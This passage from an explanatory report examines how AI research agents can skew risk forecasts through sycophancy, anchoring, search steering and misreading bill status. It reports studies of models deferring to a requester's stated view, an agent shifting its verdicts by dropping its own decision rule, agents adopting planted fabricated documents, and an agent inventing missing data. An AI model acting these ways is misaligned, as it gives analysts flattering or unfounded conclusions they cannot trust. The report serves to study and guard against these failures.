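They gave separate scores for conversational prompts, in which the user asks about a claim, and instructions, in which the user assigns a task that takes the claim for granted. They kept only instructions where the truth of the claim clearly mattered, such as a doctor asking for a report to justify a discharge. A request for a risk dossier is an instruction of this kind. The table gives scores for six leading models in August 2026. The last column applies the instruction score to an example in which a model would answer 10% to a neutral request and the stance in the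 instruction moves from 50% to 5%.

| Model | Conversation | Instruction | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 | 6.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 | 6.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 | 1.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 | 1.4% |

All 18 models that Botas and colleagues tested scored higher on instructions than in conversation. In one example, an instruction to produce a sign contained an exaggerated health statistic. Grok 4.6 reproduced the number, while Claude Fable 5 corrected it on the sign. The ranking of models is more reliable than the exact scores, because one of the two main judges gave instruction scores 6 to 34 points higher than the other.

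Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, also found that commands had the strongest effect. They compared how often a model chose an answer when the user nudged it toward that answer with how often it did so when the user nudged it away. Nudges generally worked better the more certain the user sounded. When Llama 4 Scout judged which of two responses was better, a confident command made it about 68 times as likely to choose the favoured one, while a nudge phrased as a question had almost no effect. The models could answer with only one word, so these ratios do not apply to a long report.

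Botas et al. and Shapira et al. disagree about what a low sycophancy score means. Botas et al. consider it good because the model's answers don't follow the user's stance, although they concede that a model with unreasonably rigid beliefs would also score well. Shapira et al. found signs of such rigidity. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in only 21% of cases, but it adopted a credible source's suggestion in only 27%, even though half of the suggestions were correct. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. The Pander Score cannot detect this trade-off between resisting users and accepting credible sources, because it excludes prompts with new evidence.

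They also differ on the cause. Botas and colleagues describe sycophancy as telling people what they want to hear, while Shapira and colleagues see a general tendency to give claims in the prompt too much weight. If an analyst replaced "I consider this very unlikely" with "many experts consider this very unlikely", the problem would probably get worse, because a claim from an expert had more influence in the experiments by Shapira and colleagues. The new wording could help if the models were only pleasing the user.

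Remedies for sycophancy can also make models less responsive to evidence. When Shapira and colleagues told models not to defer to the user, the models also became less willing to follow credible sources. Bhalla and Gligorić found that simply telling a model not to be sycophantic sometimes increased sycophancy. It worked better to have the model work out what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. This brought their measure of sycophancy close to zero for most models, and they report that the models still responded to genuine evidence.

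### No direct test on forecasts

None of these experiments tests the kind of forecast a risk analyst makes. The closest is a task in BASIL, in which a model reads part of a negotiation or other conversation and predicts how it will end. No published study appears to have varied only the requester's stated view, had an agent compile a dossier each time, and scored the resulting forecasts against what happened. The claim that sycophancy makes risk forecasts worse is therefore an inference from how models handle factual claims, moral judgments and short predictions.

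A direct test of whether a request's wording changes the forecast would need many repetitions, because forecasts vary even when the request stays the same. In *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), which tests how added news articles affect forecasts, rerunning a small model with a different random seed changed its probability by 0.06 on average, even though each forecast was the median of five samples. If an analyst requested two dossiers with opposite wording, the resulting forecasts could easily differ by that much through chance alone.

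### When the request includes a number

Requesters sometimes supply a figure, as in "my rough guess is 2%". Such a figure can act as an anchor, pulling later estimates toward it even if it is arbitrary. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people estimated what percentage of United Nations member countries were African. Those who had first seen the number 65 gave higher estimates than those who had first seen 10.

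A model should give a lot of weight to some of the numbers a requester supplies. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes the market price or crowd forecast as the most powerful single input for questions that have one, and *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) finds that most models' forecasts stay close to a market price included in the prompt. A market price combines the views of many people with money at stake, while an analyst's rough guess may carry no information, so the model has to distinguish between them.

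*Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) tests whether models follow a number they could check. Six models counted the errors in a passage. Some prompts gave no count, while others gave the true count or one that was too low or too high. GPT-5.4 and two Claude models stayed close to the number in the prompt. A count that was too low had an effect of about 2.5 standard deviations on GPT-5.4. Two Gemini models undercounted regardless of the prompt, but their counts were poor to begin with, so this isn't evidence that they resist anchoring.

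Estimating a rare risk is very different from counting errors, so the effect could be larger or smaller. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Owusu and Feldman that models can resist an anchor when they are confident, even if wrong, and tend to follow one when unsure, even if their own answer was accurate. A model is likely to be unsure about an event with few precedents, so a guess of 2% may influence the water question more than a question with a known answer.

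Results on anchoring also depend on how researchers set up the test. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) shows this with 2,430 versions of one anchoring experiment, which differ in the model, the system prompt, the distance of the anchor and how the prompt presents it. A single experiment is therefore weak evidence of how far an analyst's figure of 2% would shift a particular dossier.

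### How early finds steer the search

A search can become one-sided even if the requester expresses no opinion. If the first few pages an agent reads all report attacks on utilities, it may write more queries about attacks, open more pages about them and stop before it finds evidence that most attempts fail. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this by giving agents a fixed pool of documents for each question. Each document had a score from −1 to +1 for which side it supported and how strongly. They compared the average score of the documents an agent read with the average for the whole pool.

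Researchers ran each search twice on the same pool of documents, ranking the supporting ones first and then the opposing ones. An agent that read a representative sample would find the same average stance both times. On 200 medical review questions, the average changed by 0.24. For a public research agent working on 36 contested claims, it changed by 0.58, more than a quarter of the scale. The overall stance of the documents this agent read (for, against or neutral) differed from that of the pool 49% of the time.

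The public agent's figures come from only the first two documents it chose. An agent that reads two documents from the top of a ranked list will find whatever is ranked highest, so part of the 0.58 reflects reliance on the top results. Other results show the steering more directly. The two searches in each pair began with the same query, but by the fourth round 64% of the pairs were using different queries, and 75% had selected a different sequence of documents.

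In a separate experiment, Xiao and colleagues replaced the agent's choice of documents with random choice, and its decision about when to stop with a fixed number of rounds. The effect of document choice was fairly consistent across repeated runs (a correlation of about 0.68), but the effect of stopping was not (about 0.10), so document choice is the more consistent source of the bias.

The correction works like a survey that gives extra weight to people who rarely respond. A statistical model first predicts the score of every document in the pool. When the agent opens a document, the method subtracts the predicted score from the actual one and gives the difference more weight if the agent was unlikely to choose that document or to search for that long. Suppose the pool has ten documents, all with a predicted score of 0. A supporting document (+1) that the agent had a 50% chance of opening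 contributes 1/(10 × 0.5) = 0.2. An opposing document (−1) that it had a 5% chance of opening contributes −1/(10 × 0.05) = −2. The method averages these contributions and adds the result to the average prediction. Because one surprising document can change the total so much, a final step pulls the estimate back toward the prediction.

After the correction, sensitivity to document order fell from 0.2445 to 0.1481 on the medical questions and from 0.5849 to 0.0746 for the public agent. Much of the public agent's improvement may come from the predictions alone, since its average error was 0.573 without correction, 0.240 with predictions that ignored the search and 0.229 with the full method. At equal accuracy, Xiao and colleagues' method was less sensitive to order than a simpler one in 10 of 28 settings, with no detectable difference in the other 18. The method also requires a known pool and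 a record of the probability of every choice, which an analyst using a commercial agent on the open web does not have.

Xiao and colleagues varied the order of the documents, not the user's opinion. Their results show that a search can amplify an early lean, but not that a user can cause one by saying "I assume this is very unlikely". Such a remark could cause a lean by shaping the model's first query. People bias their own searches in this way when they type "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects", an example that *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) takes from earlier work on search engines.

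Giving the model more material does not reliably correct a bias toward what the requester expects. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) finds that adding recent news to a forecasting prompt can improve or reduce a model's accuracy, partly because the model gives too much weight to rumours.

### False documents in the requester's files

Requesters often attach files, such as an internal memo or a consultant's report, and these can introduce a false belief into the dossier more effectively than a sentence in the prompt. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested how agents handle fabricated documents. For each of 100 research tasks, they chose a false conclusion and had a model write papers, news articles, blogs and posts supporting it. They counted how many final reports endorsed the false conclusion.

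Without the fabricated documents, none did. A single fabricated document raised the rate to 54.7% on average across six combinations of open-source agent and model, and adding up to four more made little difference. The rate was 40.5% when the documents entered before the research began and 85.5% when they entered just before the agent wrote its report, when it could no longer search for contrary evidence. An analyst who adds a file at the last minute may therefore give it far more influence than if they had supplied it at the start.

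In those six set-ups the documents were among the search results. Only Google's Gemini Deep Research received them as local files, as a requester might supply them, and it could still search the web. It endorsed the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one file and 54% with three, but in only 8% when the three files appeared to come from obscure institutions. This fits the finding by Shapira and colleagues that models give more weight to credible sources, so a mistaken report from a respected consultancy is more dangerous than one from an unknown blog.

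The agents' models could recognize the documents as false when that was their task, but often accepted them while researching something else. Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with search tools had all identified as misleading, including the three models that ran the open-source agents. Telling one of the agents to verify its evidence reduced the rate from 60–76% to 37–57%. Requesters' real files are rarely fabricated, so these rates show how much influence a false file can have, not how often one misleads an agent in practice.

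### Instructions that change the verdict

Finally, a requester's expectations can affect what a model concludes from the evidence. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) separated this step from the analysis before it. They gave two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, the same survey data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Each agent completed 20 independent runs with a neutral prompt, each time choosing its own statistical models, estimating the effect and stating whether the data supported the hypothesis.

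In another 20 runs per agent, the prompt described the agent as a social scientist who believes that immigration strongly reduces this support. The average estimate hardly moved, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents. Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 5 of 20 runs, up from 2, and Codex in 4, up from 3. Differences this small could be due to chance, but 20 runs are too few to rule out a modest effect.

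A third prompt told the agents to try different defensible approaches and select the results that best matched the hypothesis. Claude Code's supporting verdicts rose from 2 of 20 (10%) to 18 of 20 (90%), but its estimates changed little. The share that were negative and statistically significant rose from 19% to 26%, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. Codex's supporting verdicts rose only from 3 of 20 to 5 of 20.

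Claude Code reached its new verdicts mostly by leaving out a decision rule. With the neutral prompt, half of its conclusions quoted a rule it had set in advance, such as requiring four of six results to be negative and significant. When it was told to find support, only 2 of 20 conclusions quoted such a rule. Twelve of those 20 plans gave no criterion, and at least 10 of those 12 runs ended in support. A reader would have noticed almost nothing from the table of estimates alone, and the conclusion alone would have misled them about the data.

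A stated belief had little effect here, although it moved probabilities in BASIL. This may be because the prompt gave the belief to the agent as a role rather than as the user's own view, or because the agents had a fixed dataset that limited what they could find. A research agent on the open web has no such limit, because it also chooses its evidence. The explicit instruction had a stronger effect, which matches the results of Botas and colleagues and of Bhalla and Gligorić. Asking a model to "find evidence that an attack is unlikely" is therefore probably riskier than telling it "I think an attack is unlikely".

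### What agreeable evidence does to confidence

A dossier that leans toward the requester's view can also make the requester too sure of it. Batista and Griffiths explain why this can happen even to a perfect reasoner. Suppose a chatbot picks examples that fit the user's hypothesis instead of drawing them at random from the world. The examples are real, but they would have fitted whether or not the hypothesis was true. A user who doesn't know how they were chosen counts each one as confirmation. Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that a large group of such users would get no closer to the truth on average, while each user would become increasingly confident in their original hypothesis.

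In an experiment to test this, 557 people saw the sequence 2-4-6 and tried to guess the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers are even. A chatbot running GPT-5.1 then showed them further sequences over three rounds. Many people guess something too narrow, such as "increases by 2". The sequence 8-10-12 fits both that guess and the real rule, so it can't show them that the guess is wrong. The table shows how many people found the rule and how their confidence changed on a scale from 0 to 100.

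| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random from sequences that obey the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |

A chatbot with no special instructions had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. In another group, the chatbot praised participants' thinking but had no instructions about which sequences to show, and 11.8% of participants found the rule. That was no worse than with the chatbot without special instructions, so flattery does not seem to have been the main problem. People did far better with random sequences because these often contradicted their guesses.

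The puzzle was abstract, and participants had little reason to care about the answer. More people also dropped out of the random-sequence group, where 16% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. A professional analyst with money at stake might be more careful, but would still have to judge evidence without knowing how the model selected it.

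In the water example, an agent that has read "I assume this is very unlikely" might return three accurate reports of utilities improving their defences. If the analyst gives each a likelihood ratio of 1/2, the estimate falls from 10% to 1.4%. But if the agent would have found three such reports whether or not an attack was coming, their combined likelihood ratio is 1, and the estimate should stay at 10%.

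## Misreading whether a bill is proposed, passed or in force

Suppose the dossier states that a federal law now requires large water utilities to keep their control systems off the internet. The analyst judges that such a law would halve the odds of a major attack and lowers the estimate from 10% to about 5%. But if the "law" is a bill still in committee, no utility has to do anything, and the estimate should stay near 10%. The same is true if Congress has passed the law but the requirement starts in 2028, because the analyst's question runs only to the end of 2027.

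Bill status is the stage a legislative proposal has reached on a given date, from draft to law in force. A model can get it wrong even when its sources are genuine and support every sentence it writes, because most web pages about a bill describe it as it stood on one day and stay online long afterwards.

### The stages of a federal bill

Both chambers of Congress have to pass a bill in the same form before it goes to the president. The table lists the main stages and a mistake a model can make at each.

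| Stage | What has happened | Typical misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion draft | Members have published a text for comment, without a bill number | The model reports a bill before Congress |
| Introduced | A member has formally submitted the bill, which now has a number and usually goes to a committee | The model takes the sponsor's announcement as a sign that Congress supports it |
| Reported by committee | A committee has voted to send the bill to the full chamber | "The House has approved the bill" |
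| Passed by one chamber | The House or the Senate has voted for it | "Congress has passed the bill" |
| Passed by both | Both chambers have agreed on one text | The model counts two different versions as one |
| Signed or vetoed | The president has approved the bill or sent it back, and two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto | The model treats a signed law as one already in force |
| In force | The law's duties apply | The model misses a later delay, amendment or repeal |

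Bills also expire at the end of each two-year Congress. A bill that has not become law by then has to be reintroduced in the next Congress under a new number. The current Congress, the 119th, ends on 3 January 2027, so in early December 2026 every pending bill has about four weeks left. If a model finds a July 2026 page in March 2027 and calls the bill "pending", it is describing a bill that has already expired.

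### How much one wrong stage changes a forecast

Members of the previous Congress (2023–2024) introduced more than 16,000 bills and joint resolutions, and less than 2% of them (274) became public law. Congress sent President Biden 287 measures, and 95% became law. He vetoed the other 13, and Congress overrode none of the vetoes.

A bill's chance of becoming law is harder to estimate for the stages between introduction and the president's desk. GovTrack, a website that follows Congress, reports that 11% of bills got past committee in 2021–2022 and about 2% became law, which implies a chance of roughly 18% for a bill that has cleared committee. A model that mistakes an introduced bill for one that has cleared committee can therefore raise an analyst's estimate from 2% to 18%. If it mistakes the bill for one awaiting the president's signature, the estimate rises to 95%. That mistake shifts the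 odds as much as evidence with a likelihood ratio of roughly 1,000.

These averages are only a starting point. Members introduce many bills they don't expect to pass, so a bill with powerful sponsors should have a better than 2% chance of passing. The chance should be much lower than the two-year average for a bill still in committee four weeks before the end of a Congress.

Clearing committee can mean little for a bill's progress. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. The headline mentions this only in its second half, so a truncated search snippet would show only that the bills had cleared committee.

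### The federal AI proposals of late 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) compared three proposals to regulate the most advanced AI models. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None is law, and they are not all at the same stage.

| Proposal | Distinctive feature | Status in early December 2026 |
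|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Schiff) | Government approval before a model's release | Announced by Schiff as introduced in the Senate |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Rep. Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Summary published on 19 November, with the full text to follow |

The last entry comes from a press release by Trahan that Targeted News Service reposted. Two weeks later, Hashim and colleagues described the revised Act as "on the table", but that doesn't establish that Trahan has formally introduced it. An analyst would need to find a new bill number to confirm that.

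Ordinary political writing blurs these distinctions. Hashim and colleagues correctly label the SAFE AI Act a discussion draft, but they also call it a bill and welcome the "introduction" of the new proposals. A model that condensed the article into one sentence could easily report that three members had introduced the SAFE AI Act. On 19 November, the same three members had announced an outline of AI safety legislation in a release from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The outline was probably an earlier version of the same proposal, but a carelessly compiled dossier might count it as a fourth proposal.

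Official documents can also mislead a model. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* is a discussion draft dated 2 June. Its bill number is blank, but its standard heading already contains the words "introduced the following bill; which was referred to the Committee on", followed by another blank. The press release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, quotes Rep. Erin Houchin as saying, "This bill creates a clear national standard". Sponsors routinely use the present tense to describe what a bill would do, and a model can mistake this for a description of existing law.

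Pages by advocacy groups are also a poor substitute for the legislative record. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) says the sponsors introduced the original FRONTIER Act "on Tuesday". LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a record of the bill's history, gives the date as Thursday 23 July. A two-day difference rarely matters, but it could decide a forecasting question whose deadline falls between the two dates.

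A page that was accurate when it was written can mislead a model later. On 15 September, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, also wrote about "three AI bills" in Congress: Kennedy's bill, a proposal by Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence, and a safety bill by Josh Hawley. None of them is among the three that Hashim and colleagues compared less than three months later. A model asked in December about "the three AI bills in Congress" could retrieve either article, and might apply the September verdict that none was moving to the bills on the December list.

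### One name, several bills

A bill's name does not reliably identify its text. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft led to the original FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte described in July as part of the same framework. It had six sponsors, three from each party. Trahan revised the Act in November, and Hashim and colleagues note that Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. A dossier that took the six sponsors from a July page and the provisions from a December one would describe a bill nobody has proposed, and would probably overstate its chances.

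Companion bills, which are matching bills in the two chambers, cause the opposite problem. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), last updated on 3 August, lists the AI Fraud Accountability Act as both H.R. 7786 and S. 3982. A model might count these as two separate attempts to pass a law, or check only the House number and miss progress in the Senate. Only one of the two has to pass both chambers, so the other can remain "introduced" even after its contents become law.

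Congress can also enact a proposal by passing a larger bill that contains its text. The June draft included text from the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). That text would give a permanent legal basis to CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI systems. If a larger bill containing it passed, the status page for the smaller Act would not show it as enacted. The question "Will Congress put CAISI into law?" can therefore resolve Yes even if the smaller Act never passes, so forecasters need to decide whether they are asking about a particular bill or about its contents.

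A bill number can end up attached to a different text. H.R. 2347 is a tax bill about damages paid to victims of sexual abuse. In the U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, four senators proposed an amendment that would replace everything after the bill's opening formula with a long reform of permits for energy projects. They also introduced the reform separately as S. 5653 on 30 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026*. If Congress adopted such an amendment, a model that looked up the bill number could report the wrong subject, and a model that relied on earlier votes could count support for the tax bill as support for the permit reform.

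Bill numbers also restart with each Congress, and this has already misled a research agent. Loffredo and Yun (2025), in *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions*, asked several models to list the major legislation of each Congress since 2013. For 2013–2014, OpenAI's Deep Research listed H.R. 3762, a bill to repeal the Affordable Care Act that President Obama had vetoed. The bill number and the outcome were correct, but the bill belonged to the next Congress and the veto came in January 2016.

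### Signed but not yet in force

A law can take effect years after it is enacted. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues report that most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If the president signed the Act on the last day of this Congress, those measures would not apply until July 2028. The forecast probability that they will bind AI companies before the end of 2027 should therefore be close to 0%, however likely the Act is to pass. The probability could be very different for a question about emergency halts.

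Legislatures can also change the date a law takes effect after it is signed. Colorado's governor signed the state's AI Act, which covers AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending, in May 2024. It was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, but in August 2025 another state law postponed this to 30 June 2026. A dossier based on a page from 2024 would give the wrong start date, even though the page was correct when written. The legislature met again before the new date, so an analyst in December 2026 also has to check what the 2026 session changed.

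A law can be in force and still not apply to a particular case. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, studied a South Korean rule that determines which companies count as small or medium-sized. New size limits took effect in January 2015, but a transitional provision let companies that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. A model that reads only the rule's main text will miss this provision and wrongly apply the new limits to those companies.

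Bae wrote the rule as a computer program and compared its output with the status that listed companies had reported. Including the transitional provision raised agreement from 83–86% to 89–90%. A risk forecaster faces the same problem when a security law exempts existing equipment, because the law may be in force while most of the vulnerable systems remain exempt.

### How well models track the law in force

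Most of the quantitative evidence concerns adopted statutes and regulations, not pending bills. It shows how well models handle effective dates and successive versions, but not how often they confuse a committee vote with passage. Some of it also comes from legal systems whose documents look quite different from American ones.

*LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on Chinese statutes without giving them the texts. One task was to give the exact date a version took effect. Another was to identify the version in force on a given date, and a third was to answer yes or no to whether a particular version was in force on a given date. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three models, with and without a "thinking" mode in which the model reasons before it answers.

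| Model | Effective date | Version in force | In force, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.6 | 60.0 | 66.9 |
| GPT-5.4, thinking | 80.6 | 58.6 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 59.5 | 64.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, thinking | 85.8 | 60.6 | 92.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.5 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, thinking | 85.4 | 57.7 | 90.8 |

With thinking turned off, Gemini gave the exact effective date 88% of the time but answered the yes-or-no question correctly only 64% of the time. The yes-or-no question is probably harder because the model has to recall the relevant dates and then compare them with the date in the question. Thinking gives it room to do so. An analyst can get a similar benefit by asking for the effective date and then comparing the dates themselves.

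Thinking helped much less with naming the version in force. On average, 85% of mistakes on this task had the right statute but the wrong version label. GPT-5.4 often left the label out, which under the test's instructions meant the original, unamended version. With thinking, omissions fell from 60% to 30% of these labelling mistakes, but invented labels rose from 8% to 19%. Some mistakes, such as writing "amendment" instead of "revision", would not mislead a forecaster.

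Access to the documents helps, but a model can still misjudge which rule applied on a given date. *Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) presents 3,050 questions about customs rules in Bangladesh, based on 644 official documents from 1969 to 2025. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 could search the documents, it correctly answered 94% of the questions that named the document to use. It correctly answered 62% when the question gave a date and the model had to work out which rule applied, and 48% when it also had to calculate the date from a phrase such as "three years later".

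The search tool caused part of this difficulty. It returned about ten clauses per question and ranked them by meaning rather than date, so it could miss a step in a rule's history. GPT-5.2 put a series of changes in the right order 66% of the time when it had all the relevant documents, but 31% when it relied on the search tool. A tool that considered dates might do better. The documents also mix Bengali and English and use two calendars, which makes them harder to read than an American statute.

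Sobhani and colleagues also tested prompts that contained the wrong version of a rule. No model scored above 28%, even with the correct documents supplied. When the correct text came from search results, it appeared above the false statement, and the best score was 25%. An answer with a wrong date could score zero, so not every failure means that the model accepted the false version. Even so, the result resembles what Shapira and colleagues found about false claims in prompts. A requester who writes "now that the SAFE AI Act is in force" may get a dossier that builds on the mistake.

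Other research suggests that a model may rely on a rule that has been replaced or apply a new one too early. Bae cites a test in which a standard search system never retrieved the correct version of French tax provisions, and another in which nine models strongly favored the newer law when they judged Chinese civil cases.

Models also make mistakes when combining a statute with its amendments. In a study of German law that Bae cites, they produced exactly the right text only half the time when applying a single amendment. If errors were independent, the text would be exactly right after three amendments only one time in eight. But the test required an exact match, and many of the differences may not have changed the law's meaning.

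In 2024, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford found that leading commercial tools for specialist legal research gave false or wrongly sourced answers to between 17% and 33% of the test questions. Those systems are now out of date, and the questions were about what the law says, not how far bills had progressed.

### Looking up the status instead of recalling it

A model doesn't have to remember a bill's status or infer it from news articles. Loffredo and Yun built CongressRA, an agent that looks it up. To measure how often Congress fails to act on important issues, the agent works in three steps:

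1. It searches *New York Times* articles for the main policy issues of a given Congress.
2. It searches summaries of more than 80,000 bills for those that address each issue.
3. It passes each bill's identifier to a function called get_bill_status(), which checks a table and returns whether the bill became law.

The identifier combines the number of the Congress, the type of bill and the bill number, so the agent can't confuse two bills called H.R. 3762. Another function retrieves a dated list of actions from congress.gov, the official record. This list is more useful to a forecaster than the status table, which shows only whether a bill became law and doesn't distinguish a bill that has just arrived in committee from one that has passed both chambers.

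Loffredo and Yun do not report how often the status lookups were correct. For 2019–2020, the agent and their manual review both found that Congress had enacted at least one relevant law on six of ten issues. The agent's overall results often differed widely from those of three commercial models, but Loffredo and Yun had no correct answer to check them against, so the comparison does not show which system was most accurate.

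In one of their examples, a correct status still led to a wrong conclusion. For 2013–2014, the agent CongressRA found 100 bills related to immigration, one of which had become law. Because of that one bill, it counted immigration as an issue on which Congress had acted, without checking what the bill did. But according to its own news summary, comprehensive immigration reform had stalled in the House, and according to all three commercial models, Congress had enacted no immigration reform.

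The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft with no bill number, so a query to a table like CongressRA's would find no entry. A model could treat this as a failed search and rely instead on a news article that calls the draft a bill. For a proposal this new, the missing entry may be the best evidence of its status, if the analyst has checked that the table is up to date.

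## Base rates with no data behind them

For many rare risks, nobody keeps a dated record like the one Congress keeps of a bill's status. If a dossier gives a base rate of 2% a year for a major attack on the water supply, the analyst may have no table to check it against, and the model may have produced the figure without one.

### What a base rate has to state

A base rate is a fraction, and an analyst can use it only if the dossier states five things:

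- The event, defined closely enough to settle doubtful cases. An attack that interrupts the drinking water of 100,000 people is much rarer than an intrusion into a utility's computers.
- The reference class, such as American utilities that serve at least 100,000 people.
- The period, meaning both the years the count covers and the unit of time in the rate.
- The number of cases in the class.
- The number of events among those cases.

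Suppose a record covers 400 large utilities for 20 years, or 8,000 utility-years, and contains two such attacks. The rate for each utility is 2/8,000, or 0.025% a year. The chance that at least one of the 400 is attacked in a given year is about 10%. Both figures are correct, though one is nearly 400 times the other. If the dossier gives only "2% a year", the analyst can't tell whether that is the risk to one utility or to the whole country.

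In 1949, Hans Reichenbach described the difficulty of choosing a class, which philosophers call the "problem of the reference class". *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes him but argues that this is not really a problem, because people construct probabilities anyway. Even on that view, the analyst needs to know which class the model used before disagreeing with it.

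### How a figure goes wrong

Utilities that haven't been attacked don't make the news, so a search tends to find reports of attacks but not the total number of utilities. An agent that has read about five attacks but doesn't know how many utilities there are can't calculate a base rate, though it can still put an unsupported one in the dossier.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that invented missing data while pooling published trials of weight gain. Its web tool reported that one source's numbers were in images it could not read. The agent then wrote a script that assumed a typical weight gain of about 2,800 grams and filled in the missing averages from fragments of text. Its results included an effect size of −2.55 with p = 0.047, which looks like a measurement. This kind of invention was rare in the study, and the agent labeled the step a "reconstruction".

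A real figure can also be attached to the wrong claim. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labelled 256 numerical claims in 18 papers by AI research agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. Checking only that a number appeared somewhere in the files would have accepted 87–95% of the misattributed ones. These agents were reporting their own experiments, so the proportions may differ in a risk dossier.

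In the water example, a survey might report the 2% figure, but for utilities that found malicious software on an office computer. An analyst who searched the cited page for "2%" would find it. *DeepFact* (2026), which classifies errors in deep research reports, calls this an "over-scope leap", a generalization beyond the population or subject of the evidence.

Models also drop the time period from rates. A 10% chance per decade is about 1% a year, so an analyst who sees only "10%" and reads it as a yearly rate can end up with a figure ten times too high. A yearly rate r becomes 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ over n years, if the years are independent and the rate is constant. At 2% a year, this gives 18% over ten years, close to the 20% from simple multiplication. At 20% a year, it gives 89%, while multiplication gives an impossible 200%.

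Finally, a model may present a round number as though it were a finding. *One Size Fits None* (2026) looked at the percentages that models recommended for investment portfolios. Without web search, 89–100% of them were multiples of 5, compared with the 20% expected if every whole number were equally likely. With search, the share fell to 63–69% for the GPT-5.4 family but only to 96% for the older GPT-4o. These percentages are recommendations, which human advisers may also round, so the result shows a habit rather than an error. But a rate calculated from a count is rarely round (three events in 140 cases is 2.1%), so a dossier that gives exactly 5% with no count probably contains a guess.

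Models do better when they calculate figures from records. In *DataSTORM* (2026), a system queried databases and cited the query behind each number. One of its authors checked 50 numerical claims and found that 86% matched the cited result, 10% did not, and the rest were unclear. None of the queries was substantively wrong. The mistakes came in reporting the results, and a reader could find them by inspecting the query and its output.

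### What an uncounted figure is worth

In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models can estimate statistics from general knowledge of a subject. They filtered public datasets by random conditions to create 178 statistics unlikely to appear in any training text, such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. Six models from 2024 and 2025 estimated each one without looking anything up.

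The models' estimates were about as accurate as an average of five random records. OpenAI's o4-mini came closer than a five-record sample on 74% of the health statistics but only 37% of the salary statistics. It came closer than a 30-record sample on 38% of the health statistics and 9% of the salary statistics. The models' stated confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy. The estimates were still useful as a starting point, because combining them with real records usually gave a better answer than the records alone.

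Five records are nearly useless for estimating a rare risk. If the true rate is 2%, five random cases will contain no event 90% of the time. Many of the benchmark's statistics are averages of quantities such as salary, so the comparison with five records may not hold for rare events.

Newer models have done much better on a different task. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the plans of economic experiments and asked them to predict the results, again without search. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for predictions that used the average effect from the other papers. The models' 80% intervals contained the result about 80% of the time and were wider for effects that were harder to predict.

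Vivalt's results suggest that a figure from a current model can be a reasonable guess even when no cases were counted. They do not establish that a model can guess the rate of a rare disaster, because Vivalt's models had detailed study plans and many of the effects were small. The error is presenting the guess as a count, because an analyst will give a count more weight.

### When the model misremembers similar events

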